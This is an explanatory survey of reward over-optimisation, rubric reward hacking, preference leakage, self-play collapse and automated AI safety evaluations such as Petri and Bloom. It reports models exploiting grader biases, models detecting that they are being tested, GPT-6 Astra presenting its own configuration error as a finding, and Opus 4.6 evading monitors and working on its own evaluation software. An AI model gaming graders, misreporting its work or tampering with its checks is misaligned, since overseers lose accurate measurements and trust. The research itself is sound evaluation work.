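Reward over-optimisation can make a model's answers worse even while its score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against those, and used the larger reward model to check whether the answers had improved.

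They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's answers are as likely as before and grows as they change. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the true score followed one of two curves:

- *R* = *d*(α − β*d*) when the small grader picked the best of *n* answers
- *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) when the language model was trained by reinforcement learning

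Here α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n* selection, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score is 0.83 when the grader picks from 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 when it picks from about 148. With 60,000 answers the true score falls to 0.66, even though the small grader's own score keeps rising throughout.

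Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. If the small grader's scores were the true scores plus random noise with the same variance as the true scores, about half of every gain would be real, and more optimisation would never make the answers worse. The curve's fall therefore suggests that the search was finding kinds of answer that the small grader consistently overrated.

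Larger graders and more training data raised the peak true score. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer has to know the true score to stop at the right moment, because the small grader's score does not show when the true score peaks.

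The "true" score in this study came from another model, so the curves describe how a model's scores diverge from those of the model it imitates. Human opinion might behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, which a developer would need to decide how much to collect.

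### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now often replace the reward model with a language model and a rubric written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ over desired features + Σ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ) over undesired ones) / Σ |*w*ₖ|,

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the grader thinks the answer has that feature and 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and −2 for a false claim. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and makes no false claim earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

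Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three panel members.

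| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the medical model trained with the weak grader was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. Between step 200 and step 450, it lost a quarter of its improvement on the medical conversations in HealthBench. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

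The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted part of what a criterion required, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. The same kinds of answers may therefore get undeserved credit from a second grader, though less often.

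Better grading did not fix a problem in the rubrics. Strong graders using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but strong graders without them preferred the model as it was before training. Training had made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. None of the criteria in these experiments had a negative weight, so adding doubtful claims carried little penalty. The graders without rubrics were also language models, and people might have valued completeness more.

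Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a known grading bias affects training. They added 0.5 to the grader's score whenever an answer contained an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight experiments, a small Qwen model learned to exploit this bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

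Training with a biased grader could make a model worse than it was before. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary grader, but only 36.1 after training with a grader that rewarded self-praise. A test graded by a different model could miss such damage. In the experiments on following instructions, the self-praising model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader also favored the habits the model had picked up. Because the bonus for self-praise was planted, these experiments show how a bias spreads through training, but not how often real graders have biases this strong.

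Some remedies make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, which raised scores from a stronger grader by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. It narrowed the gap between that grader's scores and the training grader's but did not close it. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair faults in model-written rubrics before training begins, since most other remedies leave those faults in place.

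### Preference leakage

A trained model may also score well because it has picked up the grader's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the model that writes the training data, or a closely related model, also grades the result. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of answers to train a copy of a smaller "student" model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

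For a pair of large models *i* and *j*, let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to *i*'s student. The student's average win rate over both judges is *A*ᵢ = (*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*))/2, and the *preference leakage score* is

½ × [(*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*ᵢ)/*A*ᵢ + (*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*ⱼ)/*A*ⱼ].

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%, while GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, at −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large effects involved Gemini, but the score cannot show which judge in a pair was biased, because it compares the judges only with each other.

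Using a related model as the judge reduced the problem by an amount that depended on how close the relationship was.

| Judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not recognise their own students' writing, so this bias does not come from self-recognition, which may contribute to self-preference. Yet a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students had apparently learned a style that their judges favoured but could not identify.

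Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from a large model's choices between answers instead of copying its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several corrections on examples that people had judged. Telling the grader to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. In a closed loop, the developer would have no human judgments to check such an adjustment against.

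### Self-play with a majority vote

The methods described so far mostly start with questions from elsewhere. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write the questions too. Two copies of one model play different parts: a Challenger writes mathematics questions, and a Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

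1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. The reward is highest when half the answers match, because such questions should be just within the Solver's reach. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers matched. Apart from the Solver's vote, nothing checks whether a label is right.

This initially raised Qwen3-4B's average score on established mathematics benchmarks, from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. The model's own vote could not have inflated those scores. Over the same rounds, the share of labels that matched GPT-4o's answers, which will have included some errors, fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In the fourth round, the benchmark average fell to 46.5. Smaller models started to decline sooner.

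The Solver could learn from labels chosen by vote because a vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt. On the first round's questions, the labels were right 79% of the time and the newly trained Solver 59%. By the third round, the figures were 63% and 50.5%, so the Solver had less to learn from the vote.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same method for ten rounds. The model scored 46.2 on their tests before training, peaked at 49.1 and ended at 34.6. They had GPT-5.6 Sol examine samples of the questions and found that many had no valid answer because they left out a necessary condition or contained a contradiction. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds. Among the questions the filter kept for training in round five, it was only 27.6%.

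The filter discards questions on which almost none of the Solver's answers match, but also clear questions on which nearly all of them do. A contradictory question can still pass, because it can divide the Solver's answers just as a hard one does, and the Challenger gets the same reward for both. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove bad questions, since answers to an ambiguous question tend to differ.

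The questions had also become repetitive. The penalty for similar questions compared their wording, so the Challenger could avoid it by changing the numbers or phrasing. In a sample from round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of the training data, and the penalty treated the most common type as 22 different ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues then built R-Quest. Its Solver first learns to reject invalid questions, and an unchanging copy of the original model checks for disguised repeats.

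| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct labels on valid questions in round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics average after round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

R-Quest is good evidence that self-play can run for ten rounds without collapsing, but the loop is not fully closed, because the Solver learned which questions were invalid from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. Each round mixed some of those examples back into its training. Even then, nearly half of the labels were wrong by round ten.

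Other projects also did well with a little outside information. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with a small set of labelled questions and moves on to harder, unlabelled ones. The model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger some human-written examples and mixes human questions into the training. Self-play can also prepare a model for training on human-labelled data. Qwen3-4B scored 2.35 points higher when Huang and colleagues used self-play first than when they used the human-labelled data alone.

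### Answers that a computer can check

Running a program gives an answer that does not depend on the model's judgment. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write short Python programs and inputs for them, then ran each program to get the output. The same model then had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program to fit some examples. Python checked the answers. The model's reward for writing a task rose as its success rate on that task fell, but was zero if it always or never succeeded.

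Suppose a model usually answers that Python rounds 2.5 to 3. In a vote among its own answers, 3 would probably become the label. Running the code returns 2, so the model's answer is marked wrong and training pushes it to change. Labels produced by running code also stay correct as the tasks get harder, whereas R-Zero's labels became less accurate.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had not practised any mathematics questions. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected questions. Larger models gained more, and the two largest were still improving on tests of reasoning about code after 200 training steps, while the smallest levelled off. These scores are strong evidence of real learning because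 people wrote the benchmarks and the questions had definite answers.

However, mechanical checking does not always produce the biggest gain. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score to 49.9, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.4. But R-Zero had the advantage of practising mathematics directly, and the comparison covers its early rounds, before its labels had deteriorated much.

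Running a program in Python confirms what it returns, but doesn't show whether the tasks cover what a programmer needs to know. Zhao and colleagues also had to exclude programs whose output varies, which they detected by running each one twice. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, so the reasoning that led to the answer went unchecked. A Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote reasoning that alarmed the researchers, who called it an "uh-oh moment".

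Many tasks people give an assistant, such as offering advice or writing an essay, have no answer that a program could check. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to such tasks by training the grader along with the Challenger and the Solver. A fixed grader eventually stops helping because the Solver learns to satisfy all its preferences, while a grader that learns from its own verdicts could reinforce its biases. J-Zero instead trains the grader on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well, and an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts ranks above one written in a single attempt.

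J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds, while the methods that Chu and colleagues compared it with declined after two. It beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on the others. These results are the best evidence so far for self-training on open-ended tasks. But the grader began as a reward model that another group had trained, so the loop started with outside information about what makes a good answer. The rankings also rest on assumptions that can fail. For example, if the assembled answers are usually longer but no better, the grader will learn to reward length, and the Solver will learn to write longer answers.

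## AI systems that test other AI systems for capability and safety

Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out what it can do and whether it ever behaves badly. People used to write most of the tests and read the results themselves. Language models now do much of this work. In some of Anthropic's tests, one Claude model writes the scenarios, plays the user and grades the transcripts while another takes the test.

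### From written questions to simulated conversations

An early large example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions. Many were simple yes-or-no questions about a trait, such as whether the model would object to being shut down. Crowd workers who checked the questions rated them highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. In these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a habit known as sycophancy. But a yes-or-no answer shows only what a model says it would do, and the model may act differently in a long conversation.

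Newer tools therefore simulate the conversation. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has an automated auditor that talks to the model under test over many turns while simulating users and software tools. A separate judge model then scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy, cooperation with harmful requests and similar faults. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to detect that they were being tested.

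In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 came out at the same time and lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. Independent maintenance makes it harder for one company to shape the tool in its own favour, but a developer can still run Petri on its own model with a judge model from the same family.

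### One evaluation from start to finish

Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model does one particular thing. A researcher writes a short description of the behaviour and can add example transcripts, and models carry out the rest of the evaluation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and reports results for 16 models. The behaviours measured include delusional sycophancy, in which an assistant encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs.

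| Stage | What the model does | Delusional sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explains the behaviour and how it might appear | Reads the description and two real examples |
| Ideation | Writes detailed scenarios | Might invent a user who talks to a pet by telepathy |
| Rollout | Plays the user and any software tools | Talks to the target for five turns |
| Judgment | Scores each transcript from 1 to 10 | Looks for encouragement of the belief |
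| Summary | Reports on the whole set | Describes which scenarios drew out the behaviour |

Gupta and colleagues tested each model on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour, for a total of 19,200 conversations across all models. Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator at every stage. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The four tests took only a few days to design and generate.

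Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to generate a few sample conversations and check that they capture the intended behaviour before running thousands. The check matters because Bloom reuses the explanation from the understanding stage in later stages. If the model takes "encouraging a delusion" to mean openly agreeing with it, it will write users who ask for agreement, and the judge will look for agreement. An assistant that never agrees but keeps asking eager questions about the delusion could then get a good score.

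Bloom ends with a report, but other systems also propose and test a remedy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and kept trying to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks without losing much general ability. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed, so raising a score from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap.

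The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults studied and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. To guard against score inflation, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in Petri audits and on larger models, and the improvements carried over. This is good evidence that the remedies worked. However, the researchers chose faults that already had public benchmarks, so the evidence applies to faults of that kind, and the Petri audits still depend on a model's judgment.

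### Checking the judge against people

Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by reading transcripts for its mistakes. They then scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared the scores of 11 judge models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. They note that the two Claude models probably had an advantage, because the researchers had revised the instructions in response to those models' errors.

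With 40 transcripts, an approximate 95% interval around 0.86 runs from 0.75 to 0.93, so Opus's scores clearly tracked the human ones. But three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show whether Opus is good at recognizing any particular one. A judge could be excellent at spotting flattery but poor with sabotage and still do well overall.

As with the writing tutor's rubric, a high correlation can hide a shift in every score. Suppose people score four transcripts 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge scores them 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each of the judge's scores is 2 points lower, so the order is the same and the correlation is 1, but the share of transcripts scoring at least 7 falls from three-quarters to one-quarter. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus and the human scorers agreed most often at the extremes, and the few large disagreements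 showed no systematic pattern.

They also tested Bloom on ten Claude models, each instructed to show a different odd behaviour, such as becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. They hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten from the unaltered models. The exception was the model told to promote itself, and when the researchers read the transcripts they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

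When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what the evaluator should find, which they do not know with real models. However, the altered models received exactly the same description of the behaviour as Bloom did, so if the target and the evaluator misread it in the same way, the error could go unnoticed, as it could with the simulated programming students. The experiment is strong evidence that Bloom can detect the behaviour as Claude understands the description, but weaker evidence that it detects the behaviour the researcher meant.

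None of these checks shows whether a Claude judge is more lenient with Claude models. Testing that would mean comparing the judge's scores with human scores, separately for Claude transcripts and for others. If researchers had 20 of each, and the gap between judge and human scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, their estimate of favouritism would be uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that older models gave models from their own family a bonus of around 2% of the scale, or roughly 0.2 points here. Detecting a bonus that small would take nearly 2,000 hand-scored transcripts.

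Anthropic tests its models for favouring themselves. In its test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model picks the best of several items, one of them labelled as its own, and the researchers measure how much the label changes its choice. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to repeat the comparison on four Claude models, including Opus 4.1, which was also the evaluator, and got the same ranking, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more time to reason, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own item.

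These results are reassuring about labels, but a test that measures only a label's effect would not detect a preference for familiar phrasing, because that preference would be the same with and without the label.

### Ordinary faults that automated tests miss

A clear recent example of an AI system mishandling a test of other AI systems comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria.

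In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model that would have answered 80% of the questions correctly would score only about 62% if 22% of its runs were cut off at random and counted as wrong.

A person looking at the empty answers would probably have suspected the settings. In a closed loop, the same model could then write training exercises for a weakness it had created itself. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

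Epoch published a second round in November with newer models, and its staff graded the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

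The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a model choosing between its own draft and a person's would often keep the worse one. Epoch has good reason to keep grading by hand, whether the cause is favouritism or poor judgment.

Developers' own corrections provide smaller examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, begins with a list of changes made after publication. An improved system for detecting cheating had found cases that the original system missed.

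| Test | Additional cases found | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 3 | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |

For the last row, Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. The original scores were nearly right, but all three fell after correction, as one would expect when the missed errors are undeserved passes.

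Simulated tests can also miss faults because the setting is artificial. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is a poor choice for checking whether code works or a proof is correct, and that it cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences. Some targets also detect signs of a test. During the Bloom evaluations, outputs from Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly mentioned being tested. A judge can flag and exclude these conversations, but this misses cases where the target detects signs of a test without mentioning them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also ran audits while suppressing the model's internal signals that it was being tested.

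### Rankings that depend on the tester

An automated evaluation can detect a fault in every model and still rank the models in the wrong order. Models that grade their own benchmarks can be biased toward themselves, but the choice of evaluator also affects how strongly a scenario elicits the fault. When Gupta and colleagues kept the same scenarios and judge but changed the model that played the user, some results changed a great deal. With GPT-5 as the user, the model that was supposed to grow more enthusiastic scored only about 1 point higher than an ordinary one, compared with about 6 points with other models as the user.

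They also used Kendall's *W* to measure how consistent the four Claude models' ranking for self-preference was across the evaluator's settings. *W* is 1 when every setting gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement.

| Setting that the researchers varied | Kendall's *W* |
|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0.66 |
| Length of the conversation | 0.63 |
| How much the evaluator reasoned | 0.38 |

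With four models and four levels of reasoning, unrelated rankings would produce a *W* of at least 0.38 about one time in five. Sonnet 4.5 ranked least biased under nearly every setting, so that result is fairly secure, but the order of the other three is not. A developer who ran the test once would not have known this. Gupta and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to publish the full configuration with any Bloom score.

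A model's ranking can depend on the software framework it runs in, even when no model does any grading. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks, Anthropic ran the models in the same framework and got 65.4% for Opus 4.6, 59.8% for Opus 4.5 and 57.5% for GPT-5.2-Codex. When it ran the OpenAI model in OpenAI's own framework, that model scored 64.7%, which would put it above Opus 4.5 and almost level with Opus 4.6. Even a shared framework can favour the models that happen to work well in it.

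Epoch's November results raise the same problem for benchmarks as a whole. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of its index, which combines many benchmarks. When people graded the two models' work on Epoch's tasks by hand, Fable averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The index isn't necessarily wrong, since it measures a broader range of abilities and Epoch's tasks reflect the needs of one small organization. But a manager who relied on it to choose a research assistant would have treated the two models as equals.

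### A model that works on its own evaluation

A model could deliberately influence its own assessment, which is more worrying than misjudged scenarios and unfair rankings that arise without intent. In the system card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

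Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. However, it expects the problem to grow, because hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

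The absence of evidence is less convincing because the model worked on the evaluation software. If a model with bad intentions had tampered with the tests, they might well have found nothing. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, although this ability does not show that the model wanted to use it. The disclosure shows that the model had an opportunity to affect its results, but provides no evidence that it did so.

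A model could also distort its results without any hidden goal. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, but faults in the test cause five of its correct answers to be marked wrong and five of its wrong answers to be marked right. The errors cancel out, so the score is 70. If whoever debugs the test looks only at the failures, they will repair the five unfair ones and the score will rise to 75, which is too high even though every repair was correct. Human engineers can make the same mistake, since a surprising failure attracts more attention than a success. Anthropic's search for cheating helps correct this bias because it examines answers that the test had marked right.

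Several of Anthropic's other checks are at least partly independent of the evaluation software that Opus 4.6 helped to debug. Staff reported how the model behaved in their own work, and researchers studied its internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs ran external tests. Within the company, one team wrote the report on dangerous capabilities, another criticized it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision.

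Anthropic gave particular weight to people's opinions when judging whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, because the model had already passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully replace such a researcher, even with the improvements in supporting software they expected soon, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools. On one of the automated tests, experimental supporting software more than doubled the model's performance, so the standard version had greatly understated what the model could do, even though no one had tampered with it.

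Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and gave it to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) based its review partly on its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from tests it had not released. Otherwise, it relied largely on Anthropic's report, system card and unpublished evidence.

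## Independent checks and what each one can detect

METR's review of Opus 4.6 combined METR's own measurements with evidence from Anthropic. New measurements are usually better for finding errors in a closed assessment loop, because a reviewer who only reads the results of a faulty test is likely to repeat its errors. Schools and developers can get new measurements in six main ways, none of which detects every error.

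| Check | Target too narrow | Faulty questions or answer keys | Biased grading | Exaggerated gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People score a random sample | Only if they can depart from the rubric | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Markers' time |
| Real candidates try new questions | No | Yes | No | No | Hundreds of candidates, and delay |
| Another developer's model grades | No | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Very little |
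| A program checks the answers | No | Wrong keys | Yes | No | Little, where it is possible |
| Outsiders write an audit test | Yes, if they define the skill themselves | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Writing questions and keeping them secret |
| Randomised trial with an outside outcome | Only if the outcome is broader than the target | No | No | Yes | Many students, and months of waiting |

### People scoring a random sample

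A school can check its AI tutor's grading by having teachers score some of the same essays, ideally without seeing the tutor's marks. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, compares several ways of combining human and AI marking. Having a person review every AI mark saves the exam board no work, and the reviewer may just accept the AI's mark. Another option is for a person and the AI to mark separately, so that the AI's mark cannot influence the person's, and for someone to look into the large differences.

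A trial published in June 2026 suggests that reviewers are most likely to let an error through when a mark is too low and labelled as an AI's. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that researchers gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. When the mark was too low, the teachers' corrections were 22% further from the right mark if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When the mark was too high, the label made no difference. All the teachers saw a wrong mark, so the trial measures the effect of the label but not the effect of seeing a mark at all.

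The sample also has to be random. Teachers who check only the marks that students complain about will mostly find marks that are too low.

Williamson points out that if a check finds a bad mark, the exam board may have to re-mark every answer, which would cancel the savings. Re-marking only the affected answers is cheaper, but some students would be judged by slightly different criteria from the rest.

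### Correcting the average

A random sample can also correct the model's average for all the essays it graded. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. The formula is

corrected mean = *M* − (1/*n*) Σ (*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ),

where *M* is the model's average over all the essays, *n* is the number that people also scored, and *m*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the model's and the human's scores for essay *i* in that sample.

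Suppose a model gives 10,000 essays an average score of 4.1 out of 6. People then score 200 of the essays, chosen at random, and give them scores that average 0.3 lower than the model's for the same essays. The corrected mean is 4.1 − 0.3, or 3.8. If the per-essay differences between the human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0/√200, or about 0.07, and the 95% interval is about 3.8 ± 0.14.

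*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method is unbiased for right-or-wrong labels at any sample size. The method works without knowing why the model's scores are too high. Apart from chance, the model's average is too high by the same amount on the sample as on the whole batch, so subtracting the excess measured on the sample corrects the batch average.

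A school could ignore the model and average the 200 human scores. If human scores for these essays have a standard deviation of 1.3, the interval would be plus or minus 0.18. Narrowing it to 0.14 without the model would take about 340 human scores, so the model's 10,000 scores add as much precision as about 140 more human scores. If the human scores had a standard deviation of only 1.0, the model's scores would not narrow the interval. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) makes the general point that the precision of the human-scored part depends on how much the gap between human and model scores varies.

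A later version, PPI++, gives the model's scores a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. With a large batch and the best weight, each human score adds about as much precision as 1/(1 − *r*²) human scores used alone, where *r* is the correlation between the model's scores and the human markers' scores. At a correlation of 0.7, 200 human scores combined with the model's give about the same precision as 390 human scores alone.

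The savings are limited when developers test new models. If the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A developer testing its best model may have no better grader.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the method can do worse than human scores alone when there are very few human scores. Its software, evalstats, therefore requires at least 15 human-labelled items. In about 3.7 million simulated comparisons where no real difference existed, tests using the correction produced false alarms at the intended rate, while ordinary tests on uncorrected model scores produced too many.

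### What the corrected average leaves wrong

The corrected mean does not identify which students got the wrong mark. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would fix the average, but it would penalise students whom the model had already marked too low.

Measuring bias for a small group requires a larger sample. If one essay in ten is by a student writing in a second language, a sample of 200 will include about 20 of them, so the estimate of the model's bias for that group will be uncertain by about 0.44 either way. If 1% of students have learned to fool the grader, the same sample has a 13% chance of including none of their essays.

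The correction can also go out of date. If an AI tutor teaches students to write in a style it overrates, its bias will be larger after the exercises than before. The school would need human scores for a sample of essays from both rounds to find out how much of the gain in scores came from the grader's bias.

Human scoring can't fix a wrong rubric if the scorers have to follow it. If the tutor's rubric rewards quotations instead of evidence, the corrected mean will precisely measure how well students quote rather than how well they use evidence. Human scoring can't fix a badly chosen target either, because accurate marks for quoting don't show that students needed to learn something else.

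A school can partly guard against this by asking some teachers to judge which essays argue best without using the rubric. But human marks also need evidence that they are valid. Williamson notes that the case for automated marking can often be no stronger than the evidence for the validity of human marking.

### Graders with outside help

People can also improve a model's grading by writing correct answers for it to use. *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper, compared model graders' judgments of whether chatbot answers were correct with labels from human annotators. Some of the questions were about business and finance. The graders did badly on questions they could not answer themselves, although their overall agreement with people could still look high.

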